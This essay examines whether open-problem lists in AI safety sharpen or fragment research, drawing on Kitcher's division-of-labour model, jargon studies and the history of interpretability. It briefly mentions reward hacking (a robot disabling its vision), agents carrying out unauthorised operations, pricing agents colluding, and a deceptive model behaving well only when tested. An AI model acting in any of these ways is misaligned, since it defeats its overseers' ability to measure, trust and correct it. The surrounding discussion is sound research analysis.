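# Do subfield open-problem lists sharpen or fragment AI safety research?

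## What is a subfield open-problem list, and what is the dispute?

AI safety is the research field that tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm. Its work ranges from studying how a language model stores facts to asking how a regulator could check what a data centre is computing. A subfield open-problem list is a paper, usually by many authors, that sets out the unsolved problems in one part of the field. A typical example is *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024), a 33-author paper on the technical tools that regulators and auditors would need to oversee AI. It gives example research questions for each area, and a table near the front sorts the problems by the reader's training, so that a cryptographer and a hardware engineer can each quickly find problems that suit them.

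Supporters of open-problem lists think they sharpen research by defining problems more clearly and making it easier to start work on them and recognise solutions. Critics fear that the lists fragment the field, so that fewer results, terms and people move between groups working on related problems.

### What counts as a list

A subfield open-problem list is most similar to a field-wide survey, a paper or agenda that lists problems across AI safety as a whole. The two can look almost identical and differ only in scope, which is what the worry about fragmentation concerns.

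A literature review reports what researchers have already done, though it may end with open questions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), closes with about a page of unsolved problems, such as catching rare failures while an agent is running. In a problem list, those questions fill the body of the paper. The distinction is not always clear, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the best-known problem list as a survey of 170 papers.

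An open-problem list differs from a review of current work more in purpose than in content. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, organised one chapter of its review for 2025 around what people happened to be doing. For the chapter on interpretability (research into what goes on inside a model), it pointed readers to that subfield's open-problems paper as a strong way of framing the subject, but said the framing was no use for description. That seems right, since a list is an argument about where effort should go, and it can be a good one without accurately describing where effort goes now.

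A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. "Negative side effects" began as a heading in a 2016 problem list, where it meant damage that a machine does while pursuing its goal. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), the same phrase names a dimension that scores agents on whether they carry out unauthorised operations in settings such as an operating system or a database. The phrase may not have come directly from the 2016 list, since the benchmark paper traces its theoretical basis to work at the AI company DeepMind.

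An open-problem list also differs from a funder's call for proposals, which comes with money, a deadline and rules about who may apply. Reuel and colleagues wrote for research funders as well as researchers, but a list does not commit anyone to fund the work. Their paper includes a note that authorship does not imply endorsement of every part, and other long lists carry similar notes, so a large number of authors is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

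### From 2016 to 2026

Subfield open-problem lists grew out of a paper with a wider scope. In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems they considered "ready for experimentation today" and proposed experiments for each. They thought public debate about AI accidents focused too much on superintelligent machines and had become speculative as a result. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because the quickest route runs through it (a negative side effect) or, if its reward depends on seeing no mess, disable its own vision (reward hacking). Its owners cannot check every decision about which stray objects are rubbish (scalable oversight). While learning to mop, it might push a wet mop into an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), and habits that work in an office might be dangerous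 on a factory floor (distributional shift).

The first prominent list for a single subfield was *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, December 2020), which tried to gather scattered research on cooperation under one name. Seven of its eight authors worked at DeepMind, and they prepared it for a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning (ML) conference. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, September 2021) covered the whole field again. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that researchers accepted that safety mattered but often could not tell which problems to put first or how to make progress. They proposed four areas: withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering what models aim at, and reducing dangers from how people deploy and handle models.

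Narrow lists became more common from 2024. The governance list appeared in July of that year. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) covered methods for making a model forget. In February, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covered dangers from AI systems that interact. The multi-agent report is a slightly awkward fit because it also explains how the risks arise, but it still counts as a list because it attaches research directions to every risk.

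Two more lists came out that year, one on mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering the computations inside a model) and one on the security of interacting agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites both, so at least one field-wide survey draws on the narrower lists.

New lists continued to appear in 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) covers how an organisation plans for, identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. Ziosi and colleagues place it in a tradition that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert's problems of 1900 and includes the recent lists on unlearning, governance and interpretability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, August 2026) lists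 16 open technical challenges for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A version of that paper was apparently circulating in 2025, since Ziosi and colleagues cite one with that date. Other lists may well have appeared in the same months.

### Unlearning, cooperation and interacting machines

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. Engineers cannot simply delete a fact from a language model, because training spreads facts across a vast number of numerical weights. Retraining the model without the unwanted material is very expensive, so researchers look for ways to edit the existing model instead. The most intuitive method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights so that the model predicts the unwanted examples worse. For Barez and colleagues, unlearning succeeds if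 the model no longer shows anything the unwanted examples taught it and performs no worse on unrelated tasks. They note that most research has served privacy, for instance when a person invokes European data protection law to have personal information removed. Using unlearning for safety is newer, and aims to remove dangerous abilities such as working out how to make a chemical weapon. This is difficult because a model may rebuild the ability from harmless knowledge that it still has.

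Cooperative AI is AI research that aims to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. A cooperation problem is any situation where all the parties could do better but cannot easily achieve it. Dafoe and colleagues use traffic as an example. A self-driving car needs to cross several lanes, and the car beside it would make room if the first car then moved on instead of staying in front. Both would gain, but the first car has no way to make a promise that the second can believe. Research on this problem might produce a signalling system between cars, a better-behaved car, or institutions, such as a congestion charge, that change every driver's incentives. The parties don't have to be machines, and the same paper discusses countries that fail to prepare jointly for pandemics.

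A multi-agent risk is a danger that arises, or becomes much harder to handle, when several AI systems interact. Hammond and colleagues exclude harms that a single system could cause in essentially the same way. They distinguish three kinds of failure. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude, as when pricing programs keep a market's prices high. To illustrate failed coordination, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The result shows that two systems can each follow a sensible rule and still block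 an ambulance together, but it doesn't measure how often such failures happen on real roads, because the experimenters built in the clash.

Cooperative AI and multi-agent risk overlap. For example, cars that cannot agree on who yields count as a cooperation problem in the first literature and a miscoordination risk in the second. Fragmentation would likely show up first in overlaps like this.

### Two claims that could be false

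Both sides are making claims about cause and effect, and each claim has consequences that somebody could go and check.

If a list sharpens its subfield, researchers should use the central terms more consistently after it appears. They should also begin to share tests, so that teams can check each other's claimed solutions, and people and laboratories new to the topic should start publishing on it. If none of this has happened after three years, the list has not sharpened the subfield. Frequent citation doesn't show otherwise, because authors may cite the list only as background.

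Some evidence suggests that problem lists could sharpen research. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026), a study of papers that argue for a view at two machine learning conferences, concludes that such a paper shifts a research agenda when others can build on it, test against it or contest it. A problem list could meet that standard, although the finding may not carry over from position papers. Clear definitions can also be too narrow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* compared three of the 2016 problems with real cases to look for aspects that existing frameworks do not handle well. Hendrycks and colleagues raised a related complaint about shared tests. Research on robustness to attack had largely settled on one simplified version of the problem, in which the attacker may alter an input only very slightly, although real attackers can make larger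 changes. They granted that simplified problems drive progress but advised against relying on any single one.

If open-problem lists fragment AI safety research, papers in one subfield should cite related papers in others less often after a list appears. Groups should also unknowingly solve the same problem twice and start using different terms for the same thing. If citations between subfields hold steady or rise instead, and researchers in different subfields keep using the same terms, the critics are wrong about that list.

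The lists are mostly meant to counter fragmentation. Ziosi and colleagues want theirs to reduce duplicated work, and Dafoe and colleagues hoped for a common vocabulary across several disciplines. Dafoe and colleagues also warned that "cooperative AI" would blur into neighbouring ideas unless it had a precise scope. That is reasonable advice, but a precise scope also separates a subfield from its neighbours, and the intentions behind the lists are not evidence of whether they sharpen or fragment research.

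Overlap between lists doesn't settle much either. Unlearning appears in the 2024 governance list, is the sole subject of the January 2025 list, and appears again in the open-weight list. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-wrote all three, so the overlap hardly shows unconnected groups duplicating each other's work, though a critic could still call the lists three sets of instructions for the same job. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) cites both the cooperative AI list and the multi-agent report, which is a small sign of contact between those areas too, but it is only one paper.

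The same list can sharpen research within groups and fragment it between them. For example, privacy researchers might agree to judge unlearning by whether an attacker can tell that a particular record was in the training data, while safety researchers might agree to judge it by whether a dangerous ability comes back after a little retraining. Each group would then have a better test than before, but less reason to read the other's results.

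A list may also record a split that already existed. Dafoe and colleagues found work on cooperation already spread over multi-agent systems, game theory, human-machine interaction and several other areas, and the division between privacy and safety in unlearning is older than the 2025 list. Sometimes authors deliberately write for one side of an existing split. In a later co-written post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks explained that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* addressed an academic audience, much of which would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The post covered many of the same problems for readers who did care about existential risk.

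A low rate of citation between two groups in 2026 counts against a list only if the rate would have been higher without it. The list's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened after it was published and what would have happened without it. This effect is much harder to observe than a citation count, because nobody can observe the same subfield developing without its list.

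## How could a problem list make research deeper?

The most explicit argument that lists sharpen research is in Wentworth (2020), *Open Problems Create Paradigms*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. Wentworth argued that a young field gets its paradigm mainly from well-stated problems. The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used it for an achievement, such as Newton's *Principia*, that a scientific community accepts for a time as the basis of its later work. People who share a paradigm agree on which questions matter and on what would answer them.

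Wentworth gave at least half the credit for the idea to Ruby, a LessWrong user who was trying to make the forum more useful for research. Wentworth used "open problems" loosely, to include research agendas, project proposals and challenges, so the argument applies to subfield lists with little adjustment.

### Four jobs, tried on two problems

An open problem, in Wentworth's sense, defines a question, explains why it matters, gives people somewhere to start and makes solving it a source of status. Two examples show how demanding these requirements are. In an invented unlearning task, researchers must make a particular language model fail an exam on chemical weapons, even after someone has retrained it for an hour on ordinary chemistry, without lowering its score on a general exam by more than one point. Embedded agency, Wentworth's own example of a vague problem, is the question of how an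 agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about and so cannot hold a complete model of that world.

Wentworth takes defining a problem to mean setting it up so that anyone who understands the explanation can recognise a solution. His test is to imagine asking 50 researchers whether a proposed solution solves the problem. On the unlearning task, all 50 could run the same exams and get the same scores. He expected them to disagree about embedded agency, though he thought a series of explanatory posts had brought researchers much closer to agreement.

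A problem also needs context that explains why a solution would be valuable, why the problem is hard and what earlier work exists. Wentworth tied this to definition, since people choose the definition whose solution they expect to be worth more. The unlearning task is precise, but its value is poorly explained. Its one-hour limit is arbitrary, and a model that lasts an hour may fail after a day, so a team could solve the task as written without making anyone safer. Embedded agency is a vaguer problem, but its importance is easier to explain because every real machine is part of the world it acts in.

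Newcomers need a starting point. A student could begin the unlearning task this afternoon by downloading a model, running gradient ascent on it and seeing how that fails, whereas embedded agency requires a lot of reading first. Ruby described a similar difficulty on LessWrong in a comment on *Open Problems Create Paradigms*. He had hoped that full-time researchers would use the forum's open-question feature to hand parts of their work to volunteers. They didn't, and he thought this was largely because the questions required so much context. A researcher might have to explain most of a project before the question made sense, and a volunteer might need months or years of study to answer it. This is probably the best argument for long lists, which have room for background that a forum question leaves out.

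Finally, a problem list can help people earn status for solving the problems on it. Wentworth argues that a problem's difficulty and importance earn status only when they are common knowledge, so that whoever solves it can count on other people already knowing that it was hard and worth solving. Someone who solved the unlearning task could point to a published list and a score, whereas someone with a good idea about embedded agency would first have to persuade people that it was an answer at all.

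Wentworth thought these four things together were a recipe for creating a field. If he was right, a good writer with a wide audience and a good set of problems should be able to create one from nothing. He called this prediction potentially testable but didn't test it in the post.

### Objections to the recipe

Ruby thought Wentworth had made it sound "a bit too easy". On Kuhn's account, an achievement founds a paradigm when it is striking enough to draw people away from their existing work and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Good writing about a problem is not that kind of achievement. Ruby did think the work on embedded agency might qualify. That poses a problem for the recipe, because embedded agency was Wentworth's example of a problem without an agreed test for solutions.

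Another commenter thought solutions create paradigms because they bring new concepts and methods, while stating a problem is only preparation. But the commenter also thought that logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, had solved an important open problem and led to little further progress. This is one person's impression, but a list can make solutions easy to recognise without making the research deeper, and supporters of lists tend to conflate the two. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, another LessWrong post, recommends asking whether a line of work is likely to open up better ones, as well as whether it looks tractable now.

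A third commenter, who preferred finding problems to solving them, complained that writing up a problem earns no status. People without a reputation struggle to get any response to a new problem, and people with a reputation are usually too busy to write one up. Long papers with many authors may help, since a junior researcher's problem can appear alongside a senior researcher's.

Wentworth himself raised the objection that matters most for lists, which is that easily explained problems reach more people and so attract more status, whether or not they are the most worth solving. He proposed a general framework for identifying important problems and recognising their solutions, which people could understand without understanding each problem. One commenter suggested letting the forum's users rank problems by importance, but a vote would probably bring back the same bias, because people find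 it hard to value what they don't understand.

Hendrycks and his co-authors tried something like this framework in their Effective Altruism Forum post, which rates problems for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Under alignment, the work of getting models to pursue the right goals, they listed making models honest, making them averse to power, building moral decision-making into them, and getting them to do research in moral philosophy. All four got the top mark for both importance and neglectedness, so those two ratings don't help anyone choose among them.

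The comments beside the ratings are more useful. Hendrycks and his co-authors called one idea behind honest AI "a very easy sell" to machine learning researchers and expected that it would soon stop being neglected. They wrote that nobody was working on automated moral philosophy. This fits Wentworth's worry that ideas get attention when they are easy to explain. But they also gave moral philosophy the lowest tractability rating of the four, and people may be avoiding it for that reason.

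Four years after the original post, Wentworth (2024) wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* that his hope of the field acquiring a paradigm and speeding up was "basically dead". He thought most researchers had chosen easy problems over plausible bottlenecks to human survival. He took this as a premise and expected many readers to reject it, so the post is weak evidence about the field. But it does suggest that the objection about status had come to matter more to him than the recipe.

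Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, pushed the objection further. A legible problem is one that company leaders and policymakers can understand. They are unlikely to release an AI system while such a problem remains open, but they may well release one with unsolved illegible problems. Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing catastrophe, because it brings release closer while the illegible problems remain. This assumes that leaders wait for solutions to the problems they understand, which is a strong assumption. If he is right, a list does more good by explaining obscure problems than by adding detail to famous ones. Dai has written such a list, *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, but he doubted that even the greatest plausible effort would get all of its problems across to the people who matter.

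### Researchers specialise anyway

Part of the case for narrow lists is that no one can keep up with a whole field. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, observed that nobody is born knowing what earlier generations discovered, and that the amount to learn grows as they discover more. New inventors can respond by studying for longer, which leaves less of a career for inventing, or by learning a narrower area and relying on colleagues for the rest. The microprocessor depended on such colleagues. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

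Jones looked for both responses in United States patents. Between 1975 and 1999 the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. The chance that a lone inventor would change technical field between one patent and the next fell by about 6% a decade, and the age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years a decade. (The ages come from an unrepresentative subset of inventors, those whose birth dates he could find online.)

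Team size also varied by field. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average and patents for amusement devices 1.41, yet in almost every field people made their first invention at about 29. To explain this, Jones built a model in which people prefer fields that are easy to learn and rich in opportunities, but avoid crowded ones. Their choices even out the rewards across fields, so everyone gets about the same amount of education, which covers a smaller share of what there is to know in a deep field.

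If the same pressure acts on AI safety, specialists will appear with or without lists, so critics should not blame the lists for all of the narrowing. A list would make it easier to reach the frontier of one subfield, since a newcomer could begin with one paper instead of hundreds. It would not make the neighbouring subfields easier to learn, so specializing would become more attractive compared with working broadly. Jones mentioned that a scientific revolution could simplify a subject and leave everyone with less to learn. A list that produced a paradigm might have that effect.

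The evidence comes from patents, and AI safety is a much younger field than pharmacology, so the pressure to specialise may be weaker there. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also challenges Jones's wider theory as a reason to think that new ideas are getting harder to find, and suggests other causes of slow growth, such as badly designed scientific institutions. The case for narrow lists requires only the more modest claim that researchers increasingly specialise.

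### Ten chemists and one molecule

Specialising is also justified because a community may do better when its members don't all make the same choice. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build toy models. They agree that crystallography gives each of them the better chance, so they all choose it. But only model-building could have worked, so they never find the structure.

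Kitcher gave each method a curve showing its chance of success with *n* people. In the simplest version the curve starts at zero, rises quickly and then flattens towards a ceiling. Because extra people add less and less, the tenth crystallographer may be worth less to the community than the first model-builder.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not Kitcher's. Suppose there are ten chemists, and that a method used by *n* of them succeeds with probability 0.8*n*/(*n* + 2) if it is crystallography and 0.6*n*/(*n* + 2) if it is model-building. Suppose the two methods succeed or fail independently.

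| Crystallographers | Model-builders | Chance crystallography works | Chance model-building works | Chance at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With six people on crystallography and four on model-building, both approaches fail with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the chance of an answer is 0.76. No other split does better. More than half of the gain comes from the first person to leave crystallography.

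The case for dividing the chemists depends heavily on the assumption that the two methods succeed or fail independently. Kitcher simplified his algebra by supposing that the methods never both succeed, but that is impossible with these curves, because their maximum probabilities of success add up to more than one. At the opposite extreme, if model-building worked only in cases where crystallography worked too, the six-four split would give a 0.60 chance of success, and the chemists should all have used the same method. So a list helps most when it divides people between approaches that would fail for different reasons.

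Kitcher's more surprising claim is that selfish chemists may divide themselves well. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the winner. With all ten on crystallography, each has about a 0.07 chance of winning. Someone who switched to model-building alone would have a 0.20 chance, so people start to switch. By Kitcher's test, they stop when nobody can gain by moving, which in this example is at six and four. (The test ignores the possibility that both methods work. If a coin toss then decided which group got the prize, they would stop at seven and three, which is nearly as good.)

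Wentworth's status reward works like Kitcher's prize. Wentworth wanted solutions to be recognisable, and Kitcher's model also needs this because it assumes that everyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. On embedded agency, researchers might not agree on who should win the prize.

### The missing cost of communication

Kitcher admitted to several simplifications, including a fixed number of equally talented chemists who have a good idea of each method's chances. He noted that people may not move between fields because retraining is difficult. An extra person can also do harm, for instance when a crowd of observers disturbs the animals they are studying.

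Kitcher's model omits the difficulty of sharing results, which is its most important omission for the argument about lists. When one group finds the structure, the whole community has it at once. Suppose instead that the six crystallographers hear about and accept the model-builders' answer only some of the time. The crystallographers find the structure themselves with probability 0.60, and only the model-builders find it with probability 0.16. If the crystallographers accept that answer in less than about 42% of those cases, they are less likely to end up with the structure than if all ten chemists had used crystallography. Jones's model has the same gap, because it assumes that specialists can form teams without effort or expense. Both arguments for dividing the work therefore assume the flow of results that critics expect lists to reduce.

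Communication matters even more when research isn't aimed at a single answer. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, thought Kitcher's approach suited races to one definite answer, such as the structure of DNA, but that most science works differently. For example, one group of chemists made artificial bases for DNA, another built them into a strand, and a third studied the molecules' behavior on computers. Each result gave other groups something to work on, provided they heard about it. Much of AI safety research looks more like this than like a race.

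### Neglected problems and crowded ones

Whether a list spreads people out depends partly on how the problems' rewards compare. Suppose the same two curves describe the chances of solving two separate problems, and the problem with the better odds is also easier to explain and brings twice the status. By Kitcher's test, eight of the ten researchers choose it and two choose the obscure one. If the problems matter equally, the harm is small, since the expected number of solutions falls only from 1.00 to 0.94. But if the obscure problem matters three times as much, the best split would put six people on it, and the community loses about 18% of the value it could have expected from that split. Crowding does serious harm when the problem that is easier to explain is the less important one, which is the case Wentworth worried about.

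A list can help most with a neglected problem that needs several people working on it at once. Kitcher also considered methods that make little progress until enough people use them. Nobody gains by being the first to switch to such a method, so everyone in a large community can get stuck using the same one. His solution was for whole laboratories to switch when their directors did. A prominent list might prompt a similar joint switch across institutions, as long as each reader expects others to act on it too.

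The kind of guidance a list gives also matters. Weisberg and Muldoon simulated scientists exploring a landscape in which each location represents a research approach and its height represents the significance of what that approach would reveal. "Loners" relied only on their own findings, "followers" leaned towards approaches that others had already tried, and "mavericks" avoided those approaches. Communities of followers did worse than communities of loners, and communities of mavericks did far better than either. In mixed communities, mavericks also made the followers more productive. The simulation used simple rules and an artificial landscape, but it suggests that recommending the approaches with the most existing work encourages researchers to be followers, while recording what others have tried and pointing to the gaps makes it easier to be a maverick.

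Labels such as "neglected" also go out of date. Kitcher's chemists spread out well because they know how many people are using each method now, whereas a published list shows how things stood when it was written. If a hundred readers see that only a handful of people work on a problem and all move to it, the label has caused the crowding it was meant to prevent. Regular updates on who is working on what would help, as would a list long enough that readers don't all choose the same three problems.

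## How could a problem list divide a field?

Both arguments for dividing the work depend on results reaching the people who could use them. A list could hinder that by giving a subfield terms that outsiders don't search for, its own workshops and reviewers, or tests of success that mean little to anyone else. Most of the evidence on these mechanisms comes from other sciences, or from parts of AI research that split for other reasons, so it supports the claim that the mechanisms exist more than the claim that lists cause them.

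### Words that outsiders don't search for

Researchers find each other's work mainly by searching for keywords and following references. When a list gives a problem a new name, people who adopt the name can find one another quickly, but people who know the problem by an older name may miss their papers. The two groups then cite each other less.

Interpretability research is already divided. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares three literatures on what was responsible for a model's output. Researchers in explainable AI look for the part of the input that mattered, those in data-centric AI look for the training examples, and those in mechanistic interpretability look for the components inside the model. All of them change something and see what happens to the output. Occlusion covers part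 of a photograph with grey squares, leave-one-out retrains the model without one of its training examples, and causal tracing disturbs components while the model is running.

The separation may keep groups from finding methods they could use. In Zhang and colleagues' table of representative methods, some techniques appear for two of the literatures but not the third. For example, the table includes methods that learn which inputs or components to mask, but no such method for training examples. A blank may only mean that Zhang and colleagues knew of no good example, or that the technique doesn't suit the problem. But a group might also be able to fill it with a borrowed method, if it knew the method existed.

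The reverse problem occurs when one word has two meanings. For Zhang and colleagues, a feature is a piece of the input, such as a pixel or a word. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the basic units of a network's internal representations, which can't be broken down into simpler independent parts. Someone who searches for "feature" will find both literatures and may take a while to notice that they are about different things.

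In *Finding Cultural Holes*, Vilhena, Foster and colleagues (2014) measured how much differences in vocabulary hinder communication across the sciences. They used citations to sort papers from JSTOR, a digital library of journals, into fields, and counted how often each field used each phrase. They treated reading as decoding. An efficient code gives common phrases short labels and rare phrases long ones. A phrase that makes up a quarter of a text gets a two-bit label, and one that makes up a sixty-fourth gets a six-bit label. They measured efficiency by dividing the average label length in a code built for the writer's field by the average length in a code built for the reader's.

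In an invented example, the writer's field uses four phrases equally often, so each takes two bits. In the reader's field, the same phrases make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/64 and 1/64 of the text, so they take 1, 2, 6 and 6 bits, or 3.75 on average. The efficiency is 2/3.75, about 53%, and nearly all of the loss comes from the two rare phrases.

Vilhena and colleagues found that communication became less efficient as fields got further apart in the citation network, but at different rates. Jargon had split up the ecological sciences, while the social sciences were relatively well integrated. So specialising doesn't by itself determine how badly jargon separates people, and those who write problem lists have some room to reduce or worsen that separation.

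Jargon may also affect how many people cite a paper. Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized Terminology Reduces the Number of Citations of Scientific Papers*, studied 21,486 articles on caves, a subject that draws on many disciplines. Articles with more jargon in their titles and abstracts received fewer citations. They concluded that jargon reduces citations, but the study was observational, and articles full of jargon may also ask narrower questions. Total citations are also an awkward measure for problem lists, because a list could lead insiders to cite its subfield's papers more and outsiders to cite them less, and the total would not show the loss.

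### Workshops and reviewers of their own

A shared list of problems makes it easier to run a workshop, because the organisers have a topic and a pool of people who know it. Their reviewers will understand the work, but they may not know that another community solved the same problem five years earlier, and then no reviewer can point this out to the authors.

Something like this happened in interpretability. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the history of two groups that study the insides of language models. The older group came from natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Its members were publishing by 2016, held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and had an interpretability track at a main NLP conference by 2020.

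The newer group started with images. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from methods that highlight the important pixels in a picture. That distinction made sense for images, but in 2021 the work moved to language models, where NLP researchers were already studying individual neurons and components. Many of the newcomers had no background in NLP, and some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI. Until mid-2023 the group mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and many NLP researchers didn't know it existed.

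When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were reinventing old tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of relevant work. Popular beginners' guides made such omissions more likely, since their reading lists on language models often started in 2021 or 2022. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a similar dispute and includes the newcomers' reply that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave.

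Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older tradition, and much of their evidence for the clash comes from social media posts, so their account is not a neutral count of duplicated work. The effect of the separate venues is also hard to isolate, because the newcomers brought a new term, different motives and different training at the same time. A problem list can't have started the split, because *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) came out after the clash. It includes a subsection on why the name has "mechanistic" in it.

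In *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress*, Balietti, Mäs and Helbing (2015) simulated scientists moving around a space of possible answers to one question. Evidence pulls them towards the correct answer, their colleagues pull them towards one another, and noise moves them at random. In this model, fragmentation slowed progress, but slow progress didn't cause fragmentation. The scientists split into more schools when they listened only to colleagues with very similar views, whereas stronger evidence kept them together and sped up their progress.

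A workshop whose reviewers all come from one subfield resembles the simulated condition in which scientists listen only to people like themselves. But the simulated scientists were all trying to answer the same question. Unlearning researchers and collusion researchers don't need to agree on an answer, so the result applies mainly to subfields whose problems overlap.

### Tests that count only inside the subfield

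A list that defines success helps researchers within a subfield compare their results, but outsiders may not accept the definition. For example, privacy and safety researchers might judge unlearning by different tests.

AI evaluation is a clearer case. Suppose a model refuses all but 3 of 10,000 requests for help with a weapon. People who build benchmarks usually report an average, here an excellent 99.97%. People who run safety evaluations often look for the worst case, and they would report three ways to get the instructions. Both groups have measured correctly, but a regulator can't judge from the average whether to worry, and a customer choosing between two models can't use the three failures to work out which is better overall.

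In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 125 papers into six such traditions by their goals, methods and research cultures. They found that different groups sometimes used the same name for different tests. Developers and regulators run "capability evaluations" to decide whether a system is safe to release, while companies that might buy the system run "capability evaluations" to find out whether it can automate a task.

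Burden and colleagues say that the traditions often overlook each other's contributions. They grouped the papers in their survey by what the researchers did rather than whom they cited, so the survey is stronger evidence that the tests differ than that researchers ignore one another. They also chose the papers for variety, so the sample can't show how common each tradition is.

Researchers who share conferences can still disagree about what counts as success. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) narrowed 37,260 abstracts from the main archive of NLP papers to 281 about making AI behaviour socially desirable. Their annotators labelled what each paper was trying to align a model to do, and the most common label was "underspecified". They also found that key terms such as "values", "safety" and "fairness" changed meaning from paper to paper. The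 annotators read only titles and abstracts, so some papers may be clearer in their full text. Still, the confusion is within one research community, and a list that made people state their targets might reduce it.

### Three complaints about different splits

*Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) makes the broadest complaint from within AI safety. It argues that alignment research is deeply split between people who study a model's behaviour and people who study its internal workings, and that the two groups rarely communicate. Reis and La Cava worry that each group can miss failures the other might catch. A deceptive model could behave well whenever it is tested, and its internal activity might be the only sign of a problem. But people who study the internals may measure something that has little bearing on how the model does its job.

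To support their claim about the split, Reis and La Cava quote Zhang and colleagues on fragmented terminology, Bereska and Gavves on "diverging terminology" that "inhibits collaboration across disciplines", and Burden and colleagues on evaluators who work in isolation. These papers don't all describe the same split. Zhang and colleagues compared three approaches within interpretability, and Burden and colleagues left interpretability out of their survey. Only the remark from Bereska and Gavves clearly concerns a gap between the study of behaviour and the study of internals.

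The complaints aren't fully independent either. Zhang and colleagues cite Saphra and Wiegreffe when they say the terminology is fragmented, so counting both papers partly counts one observation twice.

All of these papers report a split without showing that a list caused it, and several offer other causes. Reis and La Cava point out that many leading developers keep their models' weights private, so outsiders can study only the models' behaviour. Burden and colleagues emphasise the arrival of psychologists, economists and others with their own methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the confusion over "mechanistic" a historical accident. A later list could have widened any of these gaps, but showing that would require comparing the field before and after the list, and none of the papers attempted this.

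### When isolation helps

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, has argued that a community can be too well connected. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), he discussed the history of stomach ulcers. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, but a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. If fewer people had heard about the 1954 study, somebody might have kept looking.

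Zollman's earlier paper, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), has a simple model of how this can happen. Each scientist chooses between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new method that may be better or worse. Scientists use whichever method currently looks better, then update their beliefs by the rules of probability, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Since the new method produces evidence only while somebody is using it, a run of bad luck that everyone hears about can end research on it for good. Zollman found that scientists connected in a ring, each hearing from two neighbours, settled on the better method more often than scientists who all heard from one another, though the fully connected scientists reached agreement faster.

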